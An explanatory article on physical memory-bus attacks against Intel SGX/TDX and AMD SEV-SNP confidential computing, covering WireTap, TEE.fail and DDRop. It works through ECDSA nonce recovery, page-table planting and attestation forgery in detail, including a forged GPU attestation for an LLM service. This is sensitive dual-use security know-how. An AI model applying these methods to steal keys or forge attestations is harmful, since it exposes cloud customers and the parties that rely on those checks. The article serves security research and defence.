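If *n* = 23, *h* = 5, *r* = 7, *k* = 9 and *s* = 19, then *s*·*k* = 171, which leaves 10 after division by 23, and subtracting *h* leaves 5. Dividing by *r* = 7 modulo 23 is the same as multiplying by 10, because 7 × 10 = 70 leaves a remainder of 1. Since 5 × 10 = 50 leaves a remainder of 4, the private key is *d* = 4.

In this toy example, *n* is 23, so an attacker could just try all 22 possible keys. Intel's keys use a 256-bit *n*, about 10^77, but the formula works the same way.

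The attacker can easily get the other values in the formula. In *From WireTap to TEE.fail*, an analysis for the digital-asset security company Safeheron, Max He notes that Intel's server attestation sends its quotes unencrypted, unlike the older system for client machines. A hostile operator also runs the host that produces the quote and can request one at any time.

The private key is also in encrypted memory, but recording its ciphertext doesn't help an attacker. A 256-bit key fills two 16-byte encryption blocks, and each block could hold any of 2^128 values, which is too many for anyone to build a dictionary. The nonce is just as long and random, but the signing code splits it into small pieces.

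### How the nonce shows up in the ciphertext

Signing code computes a short table of multiples of *G* and splits the 256-bit nonce into slices of a few bits, because adding *G* to itself one step at a time would take far too long. For each slice of *w* bits, starting with the highest, it multiplies the running total by 2^*w* and adds the table entry that the slice selects.

In the toy example, *k* = 9 is 1001 in binary. Splitting it into two-bit slices gives 10 and 01, or 2 and 1. The table has four entries: 0, *G*, 2*G* and 3*G*.

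| Slice of *k* | Table entry used | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2*G* | 2*G* |
| 1 | *G* | 4 × 2*G* + *G* = 9*G* |

Anyone who learns that the code used 2*G* and then *G* can compute *k* = 4 × 2 + 1 = 9.

Cryptographers have long known that table lookups can leak secrets. If code fetches only the entry it needs, an attacker who sees addresses on the bus, as Lee and colleagues did with MEMBUSTER, might learn which entry it was. Careful programmers therefore write "constant-time" code, whose running time and memory addresses don't depend on the secret. Such code typically reads the whole table for every slice and keeps only the entry it needs.

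That hides the choice from someone watching addresses. But the code still has to store the chosen entry, usually in a working variable that it reuses for each slice. The variable's contents therefore depend on the slice. In the toy example, the variable has only four possible values and its address never changes, so only four ciphertexts can appear there.

#### Building a dictionary

The listener still has to find out which ciphertext stands for which entry. This requires a dictionary for the exact physical address of the working variable, because the same point encrypts differently at other addresses. The listener can't compare the variable with the table in memory, since the table is stored at different addresses.

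According to Max He, the researchers made one by writing an enclave that stored each possible table entry at that address in turn while the analyzer recorded the ciphertexts. Then they had Intel's enclave use the same physical memory for its working variable. The two sets of ciphertexts matched because all SGX enclaves on a processor share a memory encryption key, and Battering RAM also exploited this sharing.

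Intel's cryptography library uses slices that can be negative, which makes the table smaller. Each slice is a number from −16 to 16, so the dictionary needs only 33 entries. A 256-bit nonce has about 52 slices. The listener matches the recorded value for each slice against the dictionary, joins the slices to get *k*, and computes *d* with the formula above.

The recording doesn't have to be perfect. If three slices were unreadable, there would be 33^3 = 35,937 possible nonces. The attacker could use an ordinary computer to quickly compute *kG* for each one and see which gives the known value of *r*.

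The researchers had first confirmed in a test enclave that changing a value and then restoring it brought back the original ciphertext.

### Recording the bus for under $1,000

For years, the usual cost estimate for this equipment was $170,000, the figure Lee and colleagues gave for a commercial analyzer. Chuang and colleagues call such figures vast overestimates. They built their DDR5 interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and parts from secondhand marketplaces, and they used outdated logic analyzers that the manufacturer had not intended for memory this fast.

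An old analyzer was good enough partly because the researchers slowed the memory down. In WireTap, they ran the DDR4 bus at 1,333 million transfers per second, according to Keysight, while DDR4 normally runs at 1,600 to 3,200 million. The SPD chip reports the memory speed at startup, among other settings, and the server's owner can choose a lower speed. Max He says they also slowed the DDR5 memory.

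The attacks also needed very little data. If each slice of the nonce puts one 64-byte line on the bus, an attacker needs to record only about 3 KB per signature. The analyzer can filter out almost all other traffic and start recording when a chosen address appears.

#### What the host software does

By controlling the host, the attacker can make the right 3 KB appear at the right moment. The operating system chooses which physical memory an enclave gets, so it can put the working variable on the module with the interposer.

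The host also has to force the variable out of the processor's caches. A signing routine uses so little memory that it could otherwise run without a cache miss, and the analyzer would record nothing.

Finally, the host has to stop the enclave between slices, or later values could overwrite earlier ones before they reached the bus. SGX lets the operating system manage the enclave's page tables. If the operating system withdraws access to a page, the processor halts the enclave when it next touches that page and returns control to the operating system. This technique, called a controlled-channel attack, shows the host roughly where the enclave is in its code. The host can also use each stop to clear the caches and synchronize the analyzer.

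None of this breaks the isolation that SGX promises against software, because the operating system never sees the enclave's data.

#### How much the cost really fell

The researchers achieved most of the drop from $170,000 to under $1,000 by working out how little they needed to record. The $1,000 excludes the server and the many hours of expert work behind the first successful attack.

The lower figure, though, is the right one for judging who could carry out such an attack. A determined hobbyist can afford it, and people who repeat published work have less to figure out.

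Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that one version of the TEE.fail setup fits in a 17-inch briefcase and could be smuggled into a data center. The team built a larger version for attackers who own the server and don't need to hide the equipment.

### The keys taken from Intel servers

WireTap targeted the Quoting Enclave, the Intel enclave that signs SGX attestation reports, on a DDR4 server. The researchers extracted its attestation key in about 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. With that key, they could sign a report for any code, even code running outside an enclave.

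TEE.fail targeted a key one step higher in Intel's chain of signatures. On a fully updated 5th Generation Xeon machine with DDR5 memory, Chuang and colleagues recovered the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from the enclave that certifies attestation keys. They needed to observe only one signing operation.

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign as one particular Quoting Enclave, but with a stolen PCK they can certify new attestation keys and use those on any computer. The certification enclave is an SGX enclave even on a server that customers use only for TDX, so TDX's separate key for each CVM doesn't protect the PCK.

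As with Battering RAM, the attacker can remove the interposer after extracting the key and keep forging reports. Goodin describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

*TEE Anchor* notes that attestation keys, in which it includes the PCK, change whenever the machine's trusted firmware is updated. Once Intel requires the newer version, a careful relying party will reject reports that depend on a key stolen before the update. This helps against an intruder who had access to the server only once, but does little against a hostile owner, who can install the update, put the interposer back and extract the new key.

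#### Secrets in other enclaves

The same method works on a customer's code, so better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its transactions private, by extracting a node's private key directly from the network's enclave, without a forged report.

That key was for ECDH, which two parties use to agree on a shared secret. ECDH also multiplies a point on the curve by a secret number, but that number is the long-term private key itself. Anyone who learns all of its slices has the key and doesn't need the ECDSA formula.

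#### Why integrity checks don't help

The TEE.fail interposer is passive and can't put anything back into memory. It exploits the same deterministic encryption as a replay attack, but only to recognize values. It therefore can't carry out the replay attacks that Goodin describes, in which a TEE.fail attacker reuses copied ciphertext.

Startup checks for aliases don't detect TEE.fail because it creates none, and Intel's cryptographic integrity mode doesn't detect it because every line reaches the processor unaltered. Even a full counter tree would not stop eavesdropping if the encryption remained deterministic. The original SGX resisted eavesdropping because its encryption also used the tree's version numbers.

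Chuang and colleagues tested the Intel attack on 5th Generation Xeons. Intel's announcement about TEE.fail also lists the 4th Generation Xeon and the Xeon 6, so buying a newer Intel server did not protect against the attack when it became public.

### Ciphertext attacks on AMD before TEE.fail

AMD's customers faced this problem years earlier, because SEV-SNP let the hypervisor read a CVM's ciphertext without any special hardware.

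Mengyuan Li and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 with an attack called CipherLeaks. Whenever the hypervisor takes over from a CVM, the processor saves the CVM's registers in encrypted memory, always at the same address. The hypervisor could stop the CVM repeatedly and compare the ciphertexts. A 2022 paper extended the attack from this area to all of a CVM's memory. *Cipherfix* (2022), which proposed a software defense, reports that both attacks extracted keys from state-of-the-art constant-time code in SEV-SNP virtual machines.

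#### Learning from changes alone

*CipherGuard* (2025), another proposed defense, distinguishes dictionary attacks from "collision" attacks. In a collision attack, the attacker only needs to know whether a ciphertext changed, not what it stands for.

Constant-time code often has to swap two values, *a* and *b*, if a secret bit *c* is 1, and leave them alone if it is 0. An ordinary "if" statement would reveal *c* through its timing, so the code carries out the same steps either way:

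*t* = *c* × (*a* ⊕ *b*), then *a* ← *a* ⊕ *t* and *b* ← *b* ⊕ *t*

If *c* is 1, then *t* = *a* ⊕ *b*, and the code swaps the two values. If *c* is 0, then *t* is 0, and the code writes each value back unchanged. The instructions, timing and addresses are identical in both cases.

An attacker can still learn *c* by comparing the ciphertext before and after the swap. *Zebrafix* (2025) explains that with deterministic encryption, the ciphertext at an address changes if and only if the data there changes. Some signing code processes the nonce one bit at a time and makes such a swap for each bit, so the attacker can recover the nonce from the pattern of changes.

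Collision attacks suit SEV-SNP because they work by watching for changes, which doesn't require a dictionary. Each CVM has its own encryption key, so an attacker can't prepare a dictionary in another CVM the way the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers did with an enclave on Intel's servers.

*CipherGuard* lists vulnerable code in several widely used libraries, including ECDSA in WolfSSL 5.3.0, ECDSA and RSA in MbedTLS 3.1.0, and EdDSA in the version of OpenSSH that came with Ubuntu 20.04. The developers had followed the accepted rules for constant-time code. Those rules are designed for an attacker who can see timing and addresses but not the stored data, even in encrypted form.

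### What Ciphertext Hiding leaves exposed

AMD first responded with advice to software developers and later added Ciphertext Hiding to its Zen 5 server processors. With this option on, a hypervisor that reads a CVM's private memory gets a constant value instead of the ciphertext.

Ciphertext Hiding doesn't change how the processor encrypts data. The memory module still has to store the real ciphertext and return it when the CVM reads it, or the CVM could not recover its data. The memory controller filters what it returns to the software that made a request. An interposer copies traffic on the wires between the controller and the memory module, so this filtering doesn't affect what it captures.

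Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on a Zen 5 server by extracting a signing key from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code while it ran in a confidential virtual machine (CVM). AMD acknowledges in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that the attack compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data on a running machine, but it plans no mitigation.

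#### A customer's key and AMD's key

The OpenSSL key belongs to the customer running the CVM. The customer might use it to identify a website or sign software releases, and a thief could do the same in the customer's name. The key can't sign an AMD attestation report, so TEE.fail broke confidentiality on SEV-SNP without giving the attacker AMD's equivalent of the PCK.

AMD's attestation key, the VCEK, is less exposed to a bus listener because the AMD Secure Processor creates and uses it. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the design also tries to protect the key from flaws in the Secure Processor's own firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed. At startup, permanent code on the chip hashes the seed repeatedly:

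seed(*i* − 1) = H( seed(*i*) ), starting from the root seed at *i* = 255

Firmware with security version *v* receives a value derived from seed(*v*). Higher versions use fewer hashes. Someone who breaks old firmware can keep hashing to get the keys for still older versions, but can't reverse the hash to get the keys for newer ones. The chip repeats this process for each layer of firmware, and only the permanent code should have access to the root seed.

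Shen and Qin recovered the root seed from a 3rd Generation Epyc using only software. They exploited a flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware to run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD had protected the seed's fuses against reading but not properly against writing, which let them recover the seed. With it, they could forge a report for any firmware version, including versions that fixed the flaw they had used.

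The four thefts differ in whose key the attacker gets and what it can sign or unlock:

| Secret stolen | Where it was in use | Attack | Processor | What the thief can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel attestation key | Quoting Enclave, on the main cores | WireTap | Xeon with DDR4 | Sign SGX reports |
| Intel PCK | Certification enclave, on the main cores | TEE.fail | 5th Generation Xeon | Certify new attestation keys for SGX and TDX |
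| OpenSSL signing key | Customer's software in a CVM | TEE.fail | AMD Zen 5 | Sign as that customer |
| Root seed of AMD's VCEK | AMD Secure Processor | Shen and Qin's software attack | 3rd Generation Epyc | Sign SEV-SNP reports for any firmware version |

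## DDRop: discarding writes on a running DDR5 server

Battering RAM's method of redirecting addresses doesn't work on DDR5, where the same wires carry parts of the address and parts of the command. DDRop, the first active interposer attack on DDR5, instead makes the memory module ignore a write. The old data stays in the cell, and the processor later reads it as if it were current. On Intel TDX, DDRop used this to put a customer's CVM into debug mode and to forge attestation reports.

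De Meulemeester and colleagues from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published DDRop in September 2026, ahead of the ACM CCS security conference that November. The earlier TEE.fail attack only read data. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers call DDRop the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

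### How a write disappears

Signals on the command wires between the memory controller and the module are fast enough that electrical noise can occasionally flip a bit. A flipped bit could send data to the wrong place, so server modules check each command for errors. The controller sends a parity bit with each command, chosen to make the total number of 1s even. If a command contains five 1s, the parity bit is also 1, for a total of six. If one wire then delivers the wrong value, the module counts five or seven. Because that total is odd, the module discards the command and alerts the controller over a separate wire. The controller can then resend the command.

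DDRop exploits this safety feature. The interposer causes a parity error during a write and cuts off the alert wire. The module discards the command, as it should, but the controller never receives the alert. DDR5 modules don't confirm successful writes, so the controller has no other sign that the write failed.

Parity guards against accidental errors and uses no secret key. Anyone who can change the signal on a wire can cause an error deliberately. Encryption doesn't help either, because the attacker can discard data without understanding it. The attacker needs good timing, though, since discarding the wrong writes could corrupt the host's own data and crash the server.

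In *REFault*, three members of the team (Gloor, Jattke and Razavi) had already built a device that changes DDR5 commands in transit. They wanted to measure how many memory accesses a Rowhammer attack needs before it flips bits in neighboring rows. This meant stopping the refresh commands that normally restore the cells' charge, which no general-purpose tool could do on DDR5. REFault was for the unbuffered modules found in desktop computers, whereas DDRop targets servers.

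#### Cost and installation

The researchers built ten DDRop systems, and the parts cost $159 per system. The interposer board and its components cost $75, and the separate controller, which includes an off-the-shelf microcontroller, cost $84. These figures exclude assembly and development, but the researchers are releasing the board designs, firmware and attack code, so attackers won't have to repeat most of the development work.

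Like the Battering RAM interposer, the board consists of analog switches and doesn't record anything. It also runs at the memory's normal speed, whereas the passive interposer that Chuang and colleagues built for TEE.fail needed a slower memory bus, which someone monitoring the server might have noticed.

Installing the interposer takes minutes, and the rest of the attack is done in software. The attacker must also control the hypervisor and the BIOS. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that rogue technicians could install the interposer, someone could plant it or swap in modified modules while the hardware is in transit, or law enforcement could compel access to the machine.

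### Planting entries in TDX's page tables

Discarding a write is especially useful to an attacker when the write was meant to erase data. The researchers found such a case in how TDX sets up its page tables.

The TDX module, rather than the hypervisor, controls address translation for a CVM's private memory. It manages a separate set of secure page tables, which the processor encrypts with the CVM's own key. To give a CVM more memory, the hypervisor must call the TDX module, which checks that the page is free before adding it to the tables.

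The tables themselves also take up memory, which the hypervisor supplies one page at a time. The TDX module fills each new table with empty entries, wiping out whatever the page held before. The attack prevents this:

1. The attacker starts their own CVM, which writes data to one of its pages. The data has the format of page-table entries and lists the physical addresses that the attacker wants to reach.
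2. The hypervisor takes the page back, then offers the same physical page to the TDX module as a new page table for the same CVM.
3. The TDX module writes empty entries to the page, and the interposer discards those writes.
4. The CVM uses an address that the new table covers. The processor decrypts the table, finds the attacker's entries and follows them.

The old ciphertext decrypts correctly because the key and the physical address have not changed since the CVM wrote it. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this step works every time.

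The attacker's CVM can then direct its reads and writes to any physical address in the server's memory. The TDX module would not have created such entries, but it checks who owns a page only when it adds an entry itself, and the processor doesn't repeat the check when it follows the table.

One interposer can be enough even if the server spreads a table across several modules. Each 64-byte line of the table holds eight entries, and a single planted entry gives the attacker access to a page. The attack therefore loses little if some of the empty entries reach other modules.

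### Putting a customer's CVM into debug mode

When the attacker's CVM reads a customer's memory, it decrypts the data with its own key, so the data comes out as noise. Debug mode gets around this by letting the hypervisor read the memory as plaintext. A CVM in normal use has debug mode turned off, and the hypervisor has no legitimate way to turn it on.

The debug flag is in the CVM's control structure, which is stored in the DIMMs encrypted with the customer's key. The attacker's CVM uses a planted entry to overwrite the part that contains the flag. The processor encrypts the new value with the attacker's key, but the TDX module later decrypts it with the customer's key and gets noise. The flag is one bit of this noise, so there is a 50% chance that it is 1 and debug mode is turned on.

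If the flag comes out as 0, the attacker can write a different value and try again. Each new value produces new noise, so the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1/2)^*n*

This is 87.5% after three attempts and 99.2% after seven. On average, the attacker needs two.

The noise also scrambles neighboring settings in the same 16-byte encryption block, so the attacker saves the original ciphertext beforehand and puts it back once the hypervisor has copied the CVM's memory. This returns the flag to 0 and restores the other settings. The customer's CVM keeps running, and its attestation reports again show debug mode as off. The attack doesn't depend on any bug in the customer's software.

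The ownership bit that TDX uses in its default mode, logical integrity, doesn't prevent any of this, because the attacker's CVM counts as protected code. In the optional cryptographic integrity mode, the processor would detect that the line came from a CVM with a different key. The Hacker News reports that the researchers demonstrated the debug attack and the reading of a victim's memory only under logical integrity.

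### Forging the launch measurement

The attacker can also target the control structure of their own CVM. In this attack, the operator runs a backdoored virtual machine and wants the relying party to accept it as genuine.

The control structure is encrypted with the same key as the rest of the attacker's CVM, so whatever the CVM writes there through a planted entry decrypts to exactly the value it wrote. De Meulemeester and colleagues replaced the launch measurement with that of a legitimate workload. When the CVM then requested a report, the TDX module returned a valid one containing the false measurement. Intel's Quoting Enclave can sign this report like any other.

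TDX's four additional measurement registers offer little protection here, because backdoored firmware can supply the values that the genuine software would have produced.

In BadRAM and Battering RAM, the attacker puts a saved ciphertext of the genuine measurement back into memory, so the host has to start the genuine image at least once to get that ciphertext. With DDRop, the attacker only needs to know the measurement, which anyone with the customer's image can calculate.

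DDRop's forgery also differs from TEE.fail's, which used a stolen signing key. In DDRop, Intel's own software produces the signature on a genuine machine. The attacker has no key to use on other computers and has to plant new entries for each backdoored CVM, and Intel has no stolen key to revoke.

The key that protects the control structure determines what the attacker can do:

| | Customer's debug flag | Attacker's launch measurement |
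| --- | --- | --- |
| Control structure attacked | The customer's | The attacker's own |
| Result of the attacker's write | Noise | The value the attacker chose |
| Logical integrity | Works, with a 50% chance per attempt | Works |
| Cryptographic integrity | Does not work | Works |

Cryptographic integrity therefore helps a customer whose CVM is already running, because it blocks the debug attack, but it doesn't help a customer who is about to send a disk key to a CVM based on its attestation report.

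### Why cryptographic integrity accepts old data

In cryptographic integrity mode, the processor checks a tag on every line it reads. A matching tag shows that the processor once wrote that line at that address, but not that it was the most recent write there.

In the page-table attack, suppose the attacker's prepared entries encrypt to *C*₁ with tag *t*₁, and the empty entries encrypt to *C*₀ with tag *t*₀:

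| Event | Sent to memory | In memory afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker's CVM writes its prepared entries | *C*₁, *t*₁ | *C*₁, *t*₁ |
| The TDX module writes empty entries, and the interposer discards them | *C*₀, *t*₀ | *C*₁, *t*₁ |
| The processor reads the table | Read command only | *C*₁, *t*₁ |

At the last step, the processor computes the tag *t*₁ for *C*₁, which matches because the ciphertext, tweak, key and ownership bit are the same as when it first computed the tag. The tag *t*₀ would have been different, but the attack discarded it with the rest of the write.

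A longer tag would not stop DDRop. It would be harder to forge, but the attacker doesn't need to forge a tag because the old line already has a correct one.

The processor could reject *C*₁ only if it had a record of the later write, which the original SGX kept in its version counters. If the tag for the prepared entries had included version 1 and the processor had checked it against version 2, the check would have failed. TDX keeps no version counters in either mode.

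### Stale data on Scalable SGX and SEV-SNP

Scalable SGX and SEV-SNP also lack freshness against an attacker on the memory bus, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop works against both. However, their demonstrations of debug mode and forged attestation target TDX. For SEV-SNP, they make the more limited claim that DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines.

The page-table attack doesn't apply directly to AMD's SEV-SNP, where the hypervisor already controls the tables that translate a CVM's addresses and so gains nothing by planting entries in them. The obstacle is the Reverse Map Table, which the processor checks when the CVM accesses a page. That table is also stored in the DIMMs, as are the guest context pages that hold launch measurements. Both depend on writes reaching memory, but attacking them by discarding writes would take a different sequence of steps.

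The direct effect on SEV-SNP is that a customer's program can read an old value. The harm depends on the program, but an earlier software attack, *CacheWarp* (2024), shows that it can be serious. In that attack, the hypervisor interrupted a CVM at a chosen moment and made the processor discard recently changed data from its caches before it reached memory, so the CVM continued with the old values. The researchers used this to log in to an SSH server without a password, gain administrator rights through `sudo`, and recover an RSA private key.

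These are CacheWarp's results, and they would be harder to reproduce with DDRop. The attacker would have to force the right line out of the caches at the right moment and discard that write without losing others that the server needs. But AMD could address CacheWarp with a microcode update because that attack lost the data inside the processor. DDRop discards the write outside the processor, so such an update can't restore the missing alert.

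AMD's fix for BadRAM doesn't detect DDRop either, because DDRop creates no aliases.

### What Intel and AMD promise

De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed DDRop to Intel and AMD before publication. Both companies had already excluded this kind of attack from their security guarantees, and AMD had cited that exclusion as its reason for not mitigating TEE.fail. DDRop also requires an interposer, so the same exclusion covers it, even though it changes what the processor reads.

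Intel had stated that cryptographic integrity does not protect against replay, and the DDRop results are consistent with that limit. The forged measurement relies on old data under a single key, so it falls outside what Intel promised.

The results on TDX matter more because Intel is moving its customers to it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that TDX is to replace SGX after that generation of server processors. Customers may also see a newer server with TDX as a way to avoid Battering RAM and WireTap, which attacked SGX on DDR4 servers. TDX's separate keys are an improvement, but customers who switch still get no protection against memory that returns old data.

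## What forged attestations do to relying parties and GPU workloads

An attacker who tampers with one server can harm people who have never used it. Suppose a company sends its data to any server that produces a valid TDX report. The company checks that the signatures lead back to Intel, that the platform is "UpToDate" and that the launch measurement matches its own software. An attacker buys a server, extracts its Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) and uses it to forge a report on a laptop. The report contains the expected measurement, the company's random number and a hash of the attacker's own encryption key. The company's checks all pass, so it sends its data to a machine with no TEE.

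A signature check confirms only who signed the report. Chuang and colleagues forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. A relying party that compares the measurements with expected values would reject that quote, but a forger can just as easily enter the expected values.

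DDRop can forge reports only for CVMs on the server with the interposer. With a stolen PCK, an attacker no longer needs the server the key came from and can imitate a thousand servers from one computer. The reports would all carry the same machine's identifier, though, because Intel signed it into the PCK's certificate. A relying party that accepts only machines on its own list would reject them, unless the stolen key came from one of those machines.

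The attacker also has to get the victim to contact the fake server. Secret Network, a blockchain project that also rents out confidential servers, argued in its response to TEE.fail that outsiders would gain nothing from attacking those servers unless they could redirect users' traffic. A hostile cloud provider already controls that traffic. In a network that anyone can join, the attacker doesn't need to redirect traffic, because the other members will send secrets to any new machine that passes the checks.

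### Networks that let strangers join

Blockchain projects were natural targets for WireTap and TEE.fail. Intel and AMD expect whoever runs the data center to keep attackers away from the hardware, but Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain projects use TEEs to avoid trusting operators. Their networks are often permissionless, so anyone can add a machine, in any location, if it has a valid attestation.

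#### Secret Network's master key

Secret Network's validators, the machines that process transactions, each keep a copy of the same master key in an SGX enclave. The WireTap researchers joined the project's test network with a forged report and received that network's master key. Secret Network says the researchers extracted nothing from its live network, and that the attack put data privacy at risk but not users' funds.

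In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues used the private ECDH key they had extracted from a node's enclave to obtain the master key without forging a report.

After WireTap, Secret Network had said it was looking for ways to harden Intel's Quoting Enclave and Provisioning Certification Enclave. Even perfect hardening would not have stopped this attack, because the key leaked from the network's own enclave.

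Sharing one key among all nodes becomes riskier as the network grows. If each of 100 operators independently had a 1% chance of being both hostile and able to carry out the attack, the chance that at least one of them would succeed is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

When many operators run the same computation, a single honest one can expose a wrong answer. Adding operators doesn't help with secrecy, though, since each one who holds the key could leak it.

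#### Phala, Crust and BuilderNet

WireTap also attacked three other networks that used SGX: Phala, which runs customers' programs on its members' machines; Crust, which stores files; and IntegriTEE. In its response, Phala (2025) says that someone with a stolen attestation key could pass off a malicious enclave as genuine, obtain encryption keys, or fake the proof that a node had run a program or stored a file.

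Phala said its own network was unaffected, because a closed group of "gatekeepers" holds its master key and no new gatekeeper had joined since the network began. Outsiders therefore could not obtain the key, whatever attestation they presented.

BuilderNet, a TEE.fail target, is part of the Ethereum blockchain's trading infrastructure and handles millions of dollars each month. Its operators assemble users' transactions into blocks, and TDX is supposed to stop them from looking at those transactions or reordering them for profit. An operator who saw a large purchase coming could front-run it by buying first and selling after the price rose. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets, which would let them front-run without detection.

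Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet, made no changes in response. It replied that the researchers had attacked a lab instance, not the production system. It said the production network admits only approved operators, who must use approved clouds, and checks their IP addresses as well as their attestations.

That is a reasonable answer for BuilderNet as it runs today, but it means the network's safety depends on how Flashbots chooses operators and cloud companies, and that attestation alone would not keep a hostile operator out. Flashbots eventually wants to admit any machine that can prove it is in an approved data center, so it will need a reliable form of that proof.

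#### Projects that rely on someone else's check

A forged report can also fool projects that don't verify it themselves. Automata's programs verify Intel quotes on a blockchain, so other projects can rely on the result instead of writing their own verifier. Chuang and colleagues got a forged quote past Automata's verifier on a test network. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Automata has deployed its verifier on 11 live blockchains, and that the TEE.fail paper named ElizaOS, Espresso and Puffer's UniFi as projects that lose their guarantees as a result.

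The damage depends on each project's other safeguards. Several of Automata's users also restrict which enclaves or IP addresses they accept, or impose financial penalties for misbehavior. Restricting enclaves by identity doesn't help much, because a forger can copy an approved identity into the report.

### How a CPU and a GPU prove they work together

AI workloads usually run on a GPU. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100, but a GPU can't provide it alone, so a customer needs evidence about both the GPU and the CPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) requires an Intel CPU with TDX or an AMD CPU with SEV, and recommends SEV-SNP on AMD.

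The CVM on that processor sets up the GPU and checks it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the process by intercepting communication between NVIDIA's software and an H100, because NVIDIA has published few details:

1. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the CVM, agrees on a master secret with the GPU. Both sides derive session keys from it to protect the traffic between them.
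2. A verifier in the CVM collects the GPU's certificates, which lead from a key fused into the chip to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root and asks NVIDIA's servers whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. The verifier gets a signed report from the GPU, with hashes of its firmware and configuration, and compares them with reference values from NVIDIA. The verifier first sends a random number, which the GPU includes in the report, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains.
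4. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and start sending work.

These steps let the CVM verify that its GPU is genuine. A remote customer also needs to know that the CVM is genuine and ran the checks correctly, and only the CPU's report can show that. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential software across many servers, therefore calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor" for the pair.

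Some systems combine the two reports. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) presents a design for a marketplace of rented GPUs. The CVM puts the GPU's report into the part of the TDX quote that it can fill with its own data, so Intel's signature covers both reports. Each CVM has to produce a new quote about every 72 minutes.

This stops an ordinary intermediary from swapping one GPU report for another, but someone with a stolen PCK can still put any GPU's report into a quote and sign the combination. The regular rechecks don't help, because the attacker can forge a new quote every 72 minutes.

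### Borrowing a GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this weakness on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running ordinary software containers in TDX. By forging TDX quotes, they broke dstack's guarantees for every application that relied on it. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own.

The GPU report contains the customer's random number, the GPU's identity and measurements of its firmware, but nothing that shows which CPU the GPU is connected to. This normally isn't a problem, because an honest CVM requests the report from the GPU it is actually using. An attacker who has replaced the honest CVM can pass the random number to a real H100 somewhere else and send back that GPU's report. The report is fresh and correctly signed, but it describes a GPU that will never receive the customer's data.

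The researchers tried this with two dstack applications: a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks (interactive documents for running code) and a front end for a large language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection. A user of the language model would have had apparently valid evidence for both the CPU and the GPU, even though the operator could read every prompt.

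The attack broke the link between the two processors without compromising the GPU itself. It did not read protected GPU memory or extract an NVIDIA signing key, so NVIDIA had no stolen key to revoke. The GPU that supplied the report worked as designed, and a customer who checked its certificates more carefully would have found nothing wrong.

A better connection between the processors would not fix this. Newer systems can encrypt the PCIe link directly using the TDISP and IDE standards, which Nertney and Mandakolathur describe as a way to avoid copying data through shared memory. That helps if the encrypted link exists, but the customer learns about it from the CPU's report, and an attacker who can forge the report can falsely claim that the link is there.

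### What a memory interposer can reach on a GPU server

The dstack attack diverted the work to an unprotected machine. The situation is different if a customer's model runs in a real CVM with a real GPU and the operator attaches an interposer to one of the server's DIMMs.

The best-protected data is then in the GPU. NVIDIA says the H100's processor and its 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) share a single package, so the wires between them don't pass through a DIMM slot. Model weights and intermediate results sit in this memory unencrypted while the GPU works on them, but a memory interposer of the kind used in the five attacks can't read them.

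NVIDIA relies on packaging instead of encryption to protect on-package GPU memory. In a blog post on GPU confidential computing, Chugh quotes the company as saying that this memory "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools". Gu and colleagues say an attacker would have to open the package and probe dense internal wiring, with a high risk of destroying the chip. They class such attacks as out of scope. That judgment is based on difficulty and could change if the tools get cheaper, as bus analyzers did.

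#### The route through the CVM

To load model weights onto the GPU, the CVM typically receives an encrypted model, decrypts it in its private memory, and encrypts it again with a session key. It then puts the result in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that both the CVM and the GPU can access. The GPU copies the data from the buffer and decrypts it inside its own protected memory.

An interposer could therefore record the weights twice on the way, but only as ciphertext. The dictionary method from TEE.fail would be a poor way to decrypt them because, if each weight takes 16 bits, a 16-byte encryption block holds eight weights, with 2^128 possible combinations. Recording the staging buffer from the bus is even less useful, since the hypervisor can already read it without special hardware. The buffer's encryption also uses a counter that changes with every transfer, so a replayed message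 is rejected.

The CVM's keys, including the key that decrypts the model file and the session keys for the GPU, are a better target. A passive listener might recover one if some program in the CVM processes it a few bits at a time, as OpenSSL did with its signing nonces. Chuang and colleagues did not need to try this on the GPU's session keys because they could forge the CPU's report.

DDRop's debug attack gives an active attacker a more direct option on TDX in its default mode. It lets the hypervisor read the memory of a customer's CVM in plaintext, including any keys, prompts and answers.

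| Data | Where it is | Passive interposer | DDRop's debug attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and intermediate results in use | GPU's on-package memory | No access | No direct access |
| Weights on their way to the GPU | CVM memory, then staging buffer | Ciphertext | Readable while in CVM memory |
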